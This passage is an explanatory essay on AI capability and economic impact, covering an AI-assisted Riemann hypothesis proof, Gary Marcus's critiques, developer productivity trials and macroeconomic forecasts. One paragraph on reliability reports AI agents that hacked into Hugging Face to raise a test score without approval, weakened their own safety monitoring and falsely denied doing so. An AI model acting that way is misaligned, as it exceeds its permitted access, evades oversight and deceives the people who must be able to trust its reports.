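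AI models improved just as fast at mathematics. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, was about 5 percent when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis is an unsolved problem, so unlike a benchmark it has no answer key. It states that all the relevant zeros of a certain function lie on one line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove it but had raised the proven minimum share of those zeros on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

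Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean community verified it. Singal (2026) recounts in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that a supposed debunking soon spread online. However, Alpöge had published the code, so anyone could repeat the check.

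Claude's training data did not contain this proof, so the parrot argument fails as a prediction about what such systems can do. It also fails for less famous problems. Claude Opus 4.6 solved a question that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for several weeks. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduced in March, Knuth wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

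Developers reached these results partly by making models larger, but also by training them on problems with checkable answers and giving them tools and time. Marcus can reasonably say that pure scaling was not enough. But his warnings of diminishing returns led many readers to expect a slowdown, and progress in mathematics accelerated instead.

### How Marcus has responded

Marcus has conceded a good deal in 2026. He called the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing" and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "genuinely impressive". But he has not given up the underlying theory, and *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) gives several reasons why the proof changes less than people think.

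Marcus stresses that Claude did not work alone. Alpöge guided it for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have found the proof without such a mathematician. This is a fair correction to the excited posts he was answering. But Alpöge himself gives Claude the larger share of the credit and says it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

He also calls the proof inelegant, at 250,000 pages, and says it has yet to yield a new technique. The complaint about length was soon outdated, because a version that appeared three days after his post cut the proof from 17 million lines to 76,000. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed the shorter version in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

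Marcus's best argument is that success in mathematics may not carry over to fields where answers are harder to check. Alpöge and Claude could draw on the proof checker Lean and a library of more than two million lines of verified mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and led to little else. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and answer ordinary questions. It is still unclear whether they improve as quickly where nobody can check the answers. Marcus (2026) made a similar point in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* about hundreds of results that OpenAI had released in October. The company disclosed neither its method nor its failure rate, so outsiders could not tell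 whether it had taken a real step towards general intelligence or found a trick that works only in mathematics.

Marcus also counts the successes as evidence for his own view. In a post on X, he described the labs' growing use of symbolic tools as "absolute vindication" of a position he had held for 30 years. He did argue for hybrids when many researchers thought them unnecessary, and Lean is plainly a symbolic system. But "neurosymbolic" is now a broad term. In the proof, a neural network did much of the creative work, and the symbolic program checked it. If both a model's failures and its successes with tools support the theory, few results could count against it.

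In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus cites a Tufts University experiment that compared robot-control models on a version of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the best purely neural model. With four blocks, which neither kind of model had been trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78 percent of the time and the neural models failed every time. Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was built for this purpose, so the experiment is better evidence for using planners in robots than for any general design.

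### Where the models remain unreliable

Marcus's main concern now is whether AI can be trusted, and the evidence supports him much more on this point. In the Riemann post he writes that current AI "still isn't trustworthy enough" for many uses. He says Claude Code makes plenty of mistakes despite its strengths.

Hallucination is part of the reason. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common tests encourage it. A test that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know" rewards guessing, so developers who chase high scores end up with models that guess when uncertain. On this account, hallucination comes partly from incentives that developers can change, whereas Marcus tends to suggest it is a fixed property of neural networks.

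High scores can also mislead buyers. Meyerson and colleagues note that a benchmark might count as solved at 99 percent, yet a system that makes an error once in a hundred steps will probably fail early in a job with thousands of steps. Unlike most benchmark questions, an employee's task often comes without all the information needed to do it or a clear way to check the result, and a wrong answer may go unnoticed until a customer complains.

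In an autumn 2025 interview that Understanding AI summarized, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy complained that the usual training method judges thousands of steps by whether the final answer was right, which he compared to "sucking supervision through a straw". His criticism helps to explain why progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where the final answer is at least easy to check. Karpathy called coding agents extremely impressive but expected it to take a decade to make agents work well.

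More accurate models will make fewer mistakes in long calculations, but greater skill also makes AI agents better at getting around the controls on them. Marcus's and Bender's arguments would not lead anyone to expect this problem. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July was good enough at hacking to pursue a higher test score in a way nobody had approved. In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of the agents then falsely denied it, according to ABC News in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

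## Do people and firms get more done with AI?

A tool that does excellent work most of the time but fails unpredictably can save its user hours or waste them, depending on how long the errors take to find. Benchmarks don't measure the time saved or lost, so researchers compare work done with and without AI. Most of these comparisons are in programming, because programmers took up generative AI early and sites such as GitHub keep dated records of their work.

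Paradis, Grey and colleagues ran an early experiment at Google, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024). They gave 96 of the company's engineers a complex programming task and found that AI cut the time they needed by about 21 percent, with a wide margin of error.

### The METR trials

METR is a research organization that measures what AI models can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), its researchers Becker, Rush and colleagues wanted to test AI on real work. One earlier experiment had found a 56 percent speedup, but the task was to write a very basic web server, which models have probably seen many times in training.

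Sixteen experienced developers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, took part in the study. They listed 246 jobs that their projects needed, and these took two hours each on average. For nearly every job, a random draw with even odds decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

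The developers took 19 percent longer on jobs when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, with both groups predicting a cut of nearly 40 percent.

The developers had an average of five years' experience with their projects, so the AI could add little to what they knew. The projects were also huge, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had unwritten conventions that weren't available to the AI. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its work. They were free to work without the AI when it didn't help, but they kept using it because they were too optimistic about it.

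Becker and colleagues warned against generalizing from this result. They thought AI might well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that later models might help even these developers. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence about the tools on sale in late 2026. The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters, because many claims about AI and productivity rely on people's impressions of how much time it saves them.

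#### The follow-up

In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which had started in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers now took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR called the data unreliable, and Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained that people were sharing the 18 percent figure as proof of an "18% productivity boost".

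The trial ran into problems because developers were reluctant to give up AI. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI.

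Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI makes no difference to seven but cuts the time for the other three by 80 percent. AI would save 24 percent of the total time, but the trial would measure no saving if the developer kept those three tasks out of it. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but says the data are very weak evidence of how much. Some of this selection already occurred in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant described withholding tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

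Developers who used agents also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something else while the agent was running.

In May, METR (2026) published a survey as a cheaper, cruder way to track the same thing. The 349 technical workers who answered typically reported working three times as fast with AI, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR warned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. The 2025 trial is another reason not to take either number literally.

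### The "95 percent" figure

On August 18, 2025, *Fortune* reported that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots (trial projects) were failing (Estrada 2025, *MIT report*). The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues 2025), a report by NANDA, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) project that develops ways for AI agents to find and deal with each other. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

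They separated general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT from custom tools built for a particular task:

| Share of organizations that had | General-purpose tools | Custom tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Run a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

The 95 percent includes every organization outside the bottom-right cell, even the 80 percent that never piloted a custom tool. One in four organizations that piloted a custom tool succeeded, compared with about four in five of those that piloted general-purpose tools.

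The report also changes its definition of success. In one place, a custom tool succeeds if users or executives said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In another, it has to get beyond the pilot stage and have measurable targets. Neither definition supports the summary's claim that 95 percent of organizations are getting "zero return", since a tool can pay for itself without a marked effect. General-purpose tools did much better than custom tools, at 40 percent, but the report gives no equivalent definition of success for them, so that figure may mean little more than that organizations had put them into use.

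#### How the number traveled

*Forbes* and *Inc.* ran similar headlines. Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) collected them and criticized the report for never explaining how it arrived at 95 percent. Within days, investors were citing the report and Sam Altman's remark about a bubble as reasons to sell technology shares. Kahn's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) pointed out that earlier surveys had been about as gloomy without moving the market. In 2023, the consulting firm Capgemini had found that 88 percent of AI pilots never reached production.

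Gary Marcus then used the figure in a *New York Times* piece quoted by Understanding AI. He wrote that 95 percent of companies that ran AI pilots had found little or no return, but most of the companies in the 95 percent had not run a pilot of the kind in question. He also recommended narrow tools built for particular problems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. In business, however, specialized tools were the ones with the 5 percent success rate. Understanding AI pointed this out, but made a smaller mistake by treating the 40 percent for general-purpose tools as a share of pilots.

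The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) published the most thorough rebuttal in February. He noted that 5 percent of 52 interviews is two or three organizations, and that readers had to fill in a form to get the report. The report also recommends agents that remember and learn, and names NANDA as part of the solution, while all four authors work on such technology. Kahn had noticed the same incentive but saw no sign that NANDA had skewed its results. But Wiblin goes too far when he says that a quarter of custom AI projects "rapidly turn a profit". That quarter is two or three organizations out of about ten, and an executive's impression that productivity rose doesn't show that a project made a profit.

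Other surveys from the same year had less dramatic results. According to ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), 31 percent of companies' priority AI uses were in full production, twice the share in 2024, but only one project in four was achieving the growth its backers expected. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2025* (2025) found that 88 percent of respondents' organizations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, though most were still experimenting or running pilots.

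The NANDA report's more useful finding is that workers at more than 90 percent of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, while only 40 percent of companies had bought a subscription. One law firm spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but one of its lawyers kept using ChatGPT for drafting because she could steer it towards what she needed. A company that looks only at its official AI projects can easily miss these gains.

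### Programming in 2026

The best case for large gains comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a 28-month study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that have passed review and become part of the product. The company did not limit spending on commercial AI coding tools.

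The researchers had records of 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To find out how much of this increase was due to AI, the researchers measured how each developer's output changed after starting to use it, and compared that with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. They estimated that using AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and AI may have caused some of it too, for example through better models or automatic code review.

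Even the 1.5 figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two other methods, which compare new users only with people who had not yet started, estimate the gain from adoption at about 14 and 18 percent, but neither estimate is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and his colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

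The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't meeting the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) didn't go up either. This is somewhat reassuring about quality, but developers only revert a faulty change if somebody notices the fault, and people were checking less. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and many of the remaining reviews were approvals without a comment.

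The gains were also uneven. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, although productive people may just use AI more. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in newer parts of the code but by a statistically insignificant 12 percent in parts begun before 2022, which fits METR's finding about mature projects. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. That is small next to an engineer's salary, but spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. He and his colleagues consider the company close to a best case and its results an upper bound for the industry.

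#### More code, slightly more software

A pull request is several steps away from a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gains beyond pull requests, using GitHub records and Microsoft's data on AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each new AI user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many current "non-users" may be using AI privately.

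Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 percent. But developers worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases (finished versions that users can install). The number of lines of code rose about seventeenfold, far more than the number of releases, so it can be a very misleading measure of how much developers get done.

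Demirer and colleagues also looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps released has risen since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. Downloads and user reviews have not kept pace, according to MIT Sloan. A growing share of new apps don't attract even a modest audience. The data can't show whether these apps are poor or people need time to discover them.

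LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) concluded from this study that AI was just making developers busier. That goes too far, because 30 percent more releases is a large gain for a workplace tool. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, which can be valuable even if nobody downloads it. However, developers may start using AI just as they begin an ambitious project, which would make its effect look larger than it is. To guard against this, the researchers matched people on their previous 12 weeks of activity and ran the same test on coding tools without AI, but only a randomized trial could rule it out.

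### Outside programming

Researchers have also tested AI in customer support, law, consulting and writing. Demirer and colleagues report that most of these studies, like most programming studies, find gains of 15 to 50 percent. In the research reviewed by He and colleagues, less experienced workers benefited most in writing and customer support, but workers did worse with AI on tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most of these studies tested early chatbots, so they are a better guide to the AI tools of 2023 and 2024 than to the agents now on sale.

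AI agents were slow to succeed at office work other than coding. In early 2025 Sam Altman predicted that they might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. A year later, the writer Cal Newport replied in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that no agents comparable to the coding ones had appeared for other kinds of work. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an option from a menu on a real-estate website. Newport's assessment of 2025 was fair, but GPT-6.2's skill at operating a computer suggests that agents are getting better at tasks like this one.

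Several companies told the NANDA researchers that they saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending contracts with outside firms for customer service and document processing. These were among the larger savings described, but they are the companies' own accounts, and the researchers chose them as their best cases. The pattern in publishing resembles that in the app stores. A study by Reimers and Waldfogel, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell.

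### Why gains shrink on the way to the customer

Suppose a task takes up 30 percent of a job, and AI lets the worker do it twice as fast. In a 40-hour week, the task shrinks from 12 hours to six, which frees 15 percent of the worker's time. If the worker spends those six hours on the same mix of work as before, output rises by about 18 percent (1 ÷ 0.85). The general formula is known as Amdahl's law. If a task takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, total output is multiplied by

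1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if AI did the task instantly, this worker's output would rise by only 43 percent, because the other 28 hours would remain. The example is close to a programmer's job, since Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25 to 35 percent of the work in software development.

The gain can shrink further. If checking the AI's work takes two of the six hours, and the worker loses another two waiting for colleagues who are no faster, two useful hours remain, or 5 percent of the week. If people in this job account for a fifth of the firm's payroll, the firm gains about 1 percent of its total labor, and it still has to pay for the AI. These later numbers are invented, but they show how an employee can truthfully report working twice as fast on a task while the firm's accounts hardly change. This is also one reason the gains are hard to find in national statistics.

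When AI saves a firm time, customers benefit only if the firm uses that time to make something they want or lowers its prices. Competition may force it to lower them, as it has forced the AI labs to lower theirs.

Time saved can also be a poor measure of AI's benefit. Epoch AI points out that without AI, engineers would build less or build something else, rather than write the same code more slowly. A program that would have taken a month to write by hand may be worth only a day's work to its user, so counting the whole month as a saving overstates the benefit.

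Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR explains that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa still estimates that coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher gets done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but others at METR disagree. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026), a study of earlier tools, estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of new functions (small units of code) in the programming language Python in the United States, but had raised the quarterly number of code contributions by only 3.6 percent. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that beginners used AI most, but the gains went to experienced programmers.

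Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap between code and releases to bottlenecks. Someone has to review the code, fit it into the product and decide when to release it, and extra code is a poor substitute for that work. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between code and human work at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. At that elasticity, if code and human work carry equal weight in a single stage of production, doubling the code without adding human work raises output by about 21 percent, and even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 percent.

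The company that He and colleagues studied ran into this limit. Its total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and it kept up mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. If AI reviewers are good enough, other firms can do the same and the gains from faster coding will grow. If they aren't, the company has been building up faults that nobody has found yet. The steady rate of reverts is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but only weak evidence about problems that take years to appear.

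## Why is AI hard to find in economic statistics?

If AI helps enough people get more done, output per hour should eventually rise across the economy. In the United States, output per hour in businesses outside farming grew at an annualized rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Forecasters had expected 2.8 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026).

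Quarterly figures are volatile, however, and the previous quarter's was 2.1 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports the same growth over the year to the third quarter. That is close to the average since 1947, which MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts at about 2 percent. It is well above the rate of roughly 1 percent in 2008–2017, so growth has picked up, but the total doesn't show whether AI is the cause.

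The economists interviewed for Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) explained productivity growth without mentioning AI. Consumers and businesses were spending heavily, while total hours worked grew slowly because hiring was weak and the labor force was barely growing. Output per hour rises in those conditions whether employers have given the work to AI or just can't find people. New data centers make AI's effect even harder to isolate, since workers with more equipment produce more per hour even if nobody has found a better way to work. Economists therefore also look at total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't account for.

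### Acemoglu's estimate

Before looking for AI in the statistics, it helps to know how large its effect should be. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, gave the best-known low estimate in a 2024 paper, "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI". It rests on Hulten's theorem, which holds for small improvements in an economy whose markets work well:

TFP gain = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

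Acemoglu built each of these two numbers from two others. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists them, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. Tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up make up about 20 percent of GDP.
2. Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years. The affected share of the economy is therefore 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent.
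3. AI cuts the labor cost of an affected task by 27 percent.
4. Labor accounts for 53.5 percent of the cost of such tasks, so the total saving is 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4 percent.
5. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

GDP would rise somewhat more, by 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade according to MIT, because firms also invest more when technology improves.

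The inputs come from research on early systems. The 27 percent is the average of two experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support. Acemoglu left out the 56 percent speedup from the web-server experiment because the task was too narrow. He also thinks most of the available evidence comes from tasks that are fairly easy for AI, and that firms will save less on work that depends on context. He therefore treats 0.66 percent as an upper bound.

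#### Which assumption matters most

Aghion and Bunel's *AI and Growth* (2024) uses larger numbers in Acemoglu's formula and gets a gain about ten times as large. The last column of this table shows Acemoglu's calculation with one input changed at a time.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
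| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| Ten-year TFP gain | 0.66% | 6.8% | |

The disagreement is mostly about how much of the economy AI will reach. The top two inputs together multiply the result by 6.5, and the other two by only 1.6. Even if AI did all the labor for free in the 4.6 percent of the economy that Acemoglu expects it to reach, TFP would rise by 2.5 percent over ten years. In this framework, a better model matters mainly because firms can use it for more kinds of work.

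Acemoglu's 23 percent is the hardest of his inputs to defend. It comes from a study of computer vision, software that interprets images, and is the share of tasks for which AI would have been worth its cost at the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent. But their 60 percent for exposed tasks is also hard to defend. It comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, which did not measure shares of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the two would be similar. Replacing only Acemoglu's 23 percent with 50 percent gives a gain of 1.4 percent, which is twice his figure but still tiny.

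Aghion and Bunel reach 1.24 points a year when they give every input the most generous value they consider reasonable. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives a higher estimate, about 20 percent over ten years. Its experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers found that each year of progress in frontier models cut the time a task takes by 8 percent. The paper projects from this that workers will become 175 percent more productive on exposed tasks, then multiplies that gain by the exposed share of tasks (19.9 percent) and a labor share of 57 percent. But the calculation ignores whether using AI is profitable. Applying Acemoglu's estimate that it is profitable for 23 percent of exposed tasks reduces the gain to 4.6 percent. Hulten's theorem is also unreliable for changes this large.

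### Larger estimates

Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of the bank Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth for ten years, which would make output per hour about 16 percent higher by the end. Haskel and Corrado cite a range from 0.12 points a year, Acemoglu's estimate for labor productivity, to 3.5 points, from a 2023 McKinsey report. *Miracle or Myth?*, by economists at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, predicts 0.4 to 0.9 points a year, or 0.25 to 0.6 points of TFP. Most of these studies add up savings task by task as Acemoglu does, so they differ mainly in their inputs.

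Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, extend the method into a fuller model that includes investment and unemployment. They compare three possible paths for the United States with an economy that has no AI:

- In the modest scenario, firms use AI for 4 percent of tasks by 2030, and GDP is 1.6 percent higher.
- In the substantial scenario, they use it for 12 percent of tasks. GDP is 8.3 percent higher and unemployment reaches 4.6 percent.
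- In the extreme scenario, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work, mostly in place of people. GDP is 32 percent higher, and unemployment is nearly 12 percent, as Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports.

Korinek and colleagues wrote the paper for Anthropic's research institute, and Anthropic would gain a great deal from the larger outcomes. But they attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and the modest one is only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. The paper is most useful for showing what a reader has to believe to expect each result.

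#### New tasks and faster research

Acemoglu's formula counts savings on work that people already do. Earlier technologies also created new kinds of work, and a forecast based on the office tasks of 1990 would have left out running a website. This is a serious gap in the method, but it is hard to quantify. In the MIT article, Acemoglu responds by asking where the new tasks will come from, and says, "I don't think we know those yet."

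The formula also omits AI's effect on research, which could keep raising output, whereas cheaper production raises it only once. Aghion and Bunel compare AI to the invention of calculus, which made advances in physics possible, and to better glass polishing, which let people see microbes. Their estimate of 0.68 points a year leaves this effect out, so they think the true figure could be higher. But they add that an AI system can propose millions of new materials, and someone still has to test them in a laboratory.

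Economists disagree about how much such bottlenecks matter. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Charles Jones, one of Korinek's co-authors, in which the research steps that are hardest to improve limit the whole process. It also describes a 2026 model in which runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In Korinek and colleagues' model, faster research adds well under 1 percent to labor productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. They call this a lower bound because the model leaves out some ways research and automation could speed each other up.

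The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is strong evidence that AI can do original research, but it adds almost nothing to GDP. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

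#### Has Acemoglu changed his mind?

Acemoglu's position has barely changed. In February he gave a podcast interview titled *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026). *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he told a Toronto conference in April that widespread automation would not arrive in the next few years, contrary to predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (Acemoglu, 2026), a July essay that the Chinese site Huxiu republished in translation, he expects AI to be able to take over less than 5 percent of work completely within ten years, almost the same figure as in 2024.

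The essay praises how well current models program and read medical scans, but argues that they do so only in laboratory conditions, where the task is clearly defined. This is out of date for programming. The software company that He and colleagues studied doubled its output of code changes in its ordinary work.

Acemoglu is pessimistic partly because he thinks developers waste AI's potential by building it to imitate and replace people. He would prefer tools that add to what workers know, such as one that helps teachers identify which students are likely to struggle.

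### What companies report

Models like these depend on guesses about adoption, so some economists have asked companies directly. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four surveys and checked who was answering, which makes these surveys more trustworthy than most polls about AI.

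Of these firms, 69 percent used some form of AI, ranging from 59 percent in Australia to 78 percent in the United States. Most executives used it themselves, but for an average of only an hour and a half a week. Asked about the past three years, 89 percent saw no effect on their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, and more than 90 percent saw none on employment. In the February version of the paper, the share reporting no impact was "over 80%", so both figures are cited.

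The executives chose from broad bands, such as a rise of up to 5 percent. Yotzov and colleagues assigned a value to each band and estimated from these that AI had raised productivity by 0.29 percent over three years, or about 0.1 percentage points a year. That is close to Acemoglu's 0.12.

The executives expected much more from the next three years:

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Average of all firms | US firms |
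|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +1.4% | +2.3% |
| Employment | −0.7% | −1.2% |

A productivity gain of 1.4 percent in three years would be more than Acemoglu expects in ten, but well below the 4.6 percent or so that the Goldman Sachs forecast implies for three years. Sixty percent of firms expected AI to make no difference to their productivity.

These executives have a good record of forecasting their own sales and staff numbers, but nobody has a record of forecasting AI. Chief executives and finance directors may also miss what employees gain from their private AI accounts, but if those gains don't increase the firm's sales, its sales per employee haven't changed. A bigger limitation is that the survey closed in January 2026, before most of the year's advances in AI agents.

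### Solow's paradox and the electric motor

In 1987 Robert Solow, another Nobel laureate, wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Acemoglu's July essay applies the line to AI. Solow's paradox, as economists call it, eventually eased. By Aghion and Bunel's figures, American labor productivity grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2 percent from 1996 to 2007, as businesses put computers and the internet to use. Growth then slowed to 1 percent.

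The economic historian Paul David offered an explanation in 1990, based on the electrification of factories. A 19th-century factory ran on one large source of power, at first a water wheel and later a steam engine, which turned a long shaft that ran through the building. Belts carried the motion from the shaft to the machines, so owners had to line up their machines along it, regardless of the order in which the work was done. Many early adopters of electricity just replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shaft, so they gained little.

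The large gains came when manufacturers fitted each machine with its own small motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order workers used them, which led to the assembly line. These gains came about thirty years after the invention. In Europe, productivity growth rose from 1.8 percent a year before the First World War to 3.1 percent in 1921–1932. On David's account, a company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is like the factory owner who kept the shaft.

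#### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued in a 2021 paper that firms have to retrain staff and redesign their work to benefit from a general-purpose technology, one that is useful across most of the economy. Statisticians record the wages spent on this as a cost but mostly don't count the new skills and procedures as output.

A firm with 100 employees might make 100 units a week. If it assigns ten employees to redesign the work around AI, output falls to 90 units and measured productivity drops by 10 percent, although the ten are building something valuable. When they return to their old jobs, the firm makes 115 units a week. Measured productivity has risen 28 percent from its low point, but the real improvement over the original method is 15 percent. On a graph, the dip and rise look like the letter J.

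### Can "it takes time" be tested?

These accounts are plausible, but people can also use them to excuse any disappointing result. Many technologies never produced a boom, even after a long wait. Acemoglu gives the example of speech recognition. The program Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95 percent accurate in 1997, but consumers got little out of the technology for the next twenty years because of a corporate takeover, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems.

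Past delays also don't give a firm date for AI's economic gains, because the date depends on when the count starts. Aghion and Bunel counted thirty years from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and concluded in 2024 that the gains would arrive within a few years. Counting thirty years from the release of ChatGPT instead gives the early 2050s.

If the need to reorganize is holding AI back, the firms that have reorganized most should gain first, and firms that only bought licenses should gain little. *Firm Data on AI* hints at this pattern in Britain. Information and communications firms reported a productivity gain of 0.8 percent, and professional and scientific firms 0.5 percent, compared with less than 0.3 percent for British firms as a whole. This is weak support, because the figures are executives' own estimates and AI may simply be more useful in those industries. The J-curve also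 implies that adopters are spending heavily on training and redesign. If a firm isn't doing so, hidden investment can't explain its poor results.

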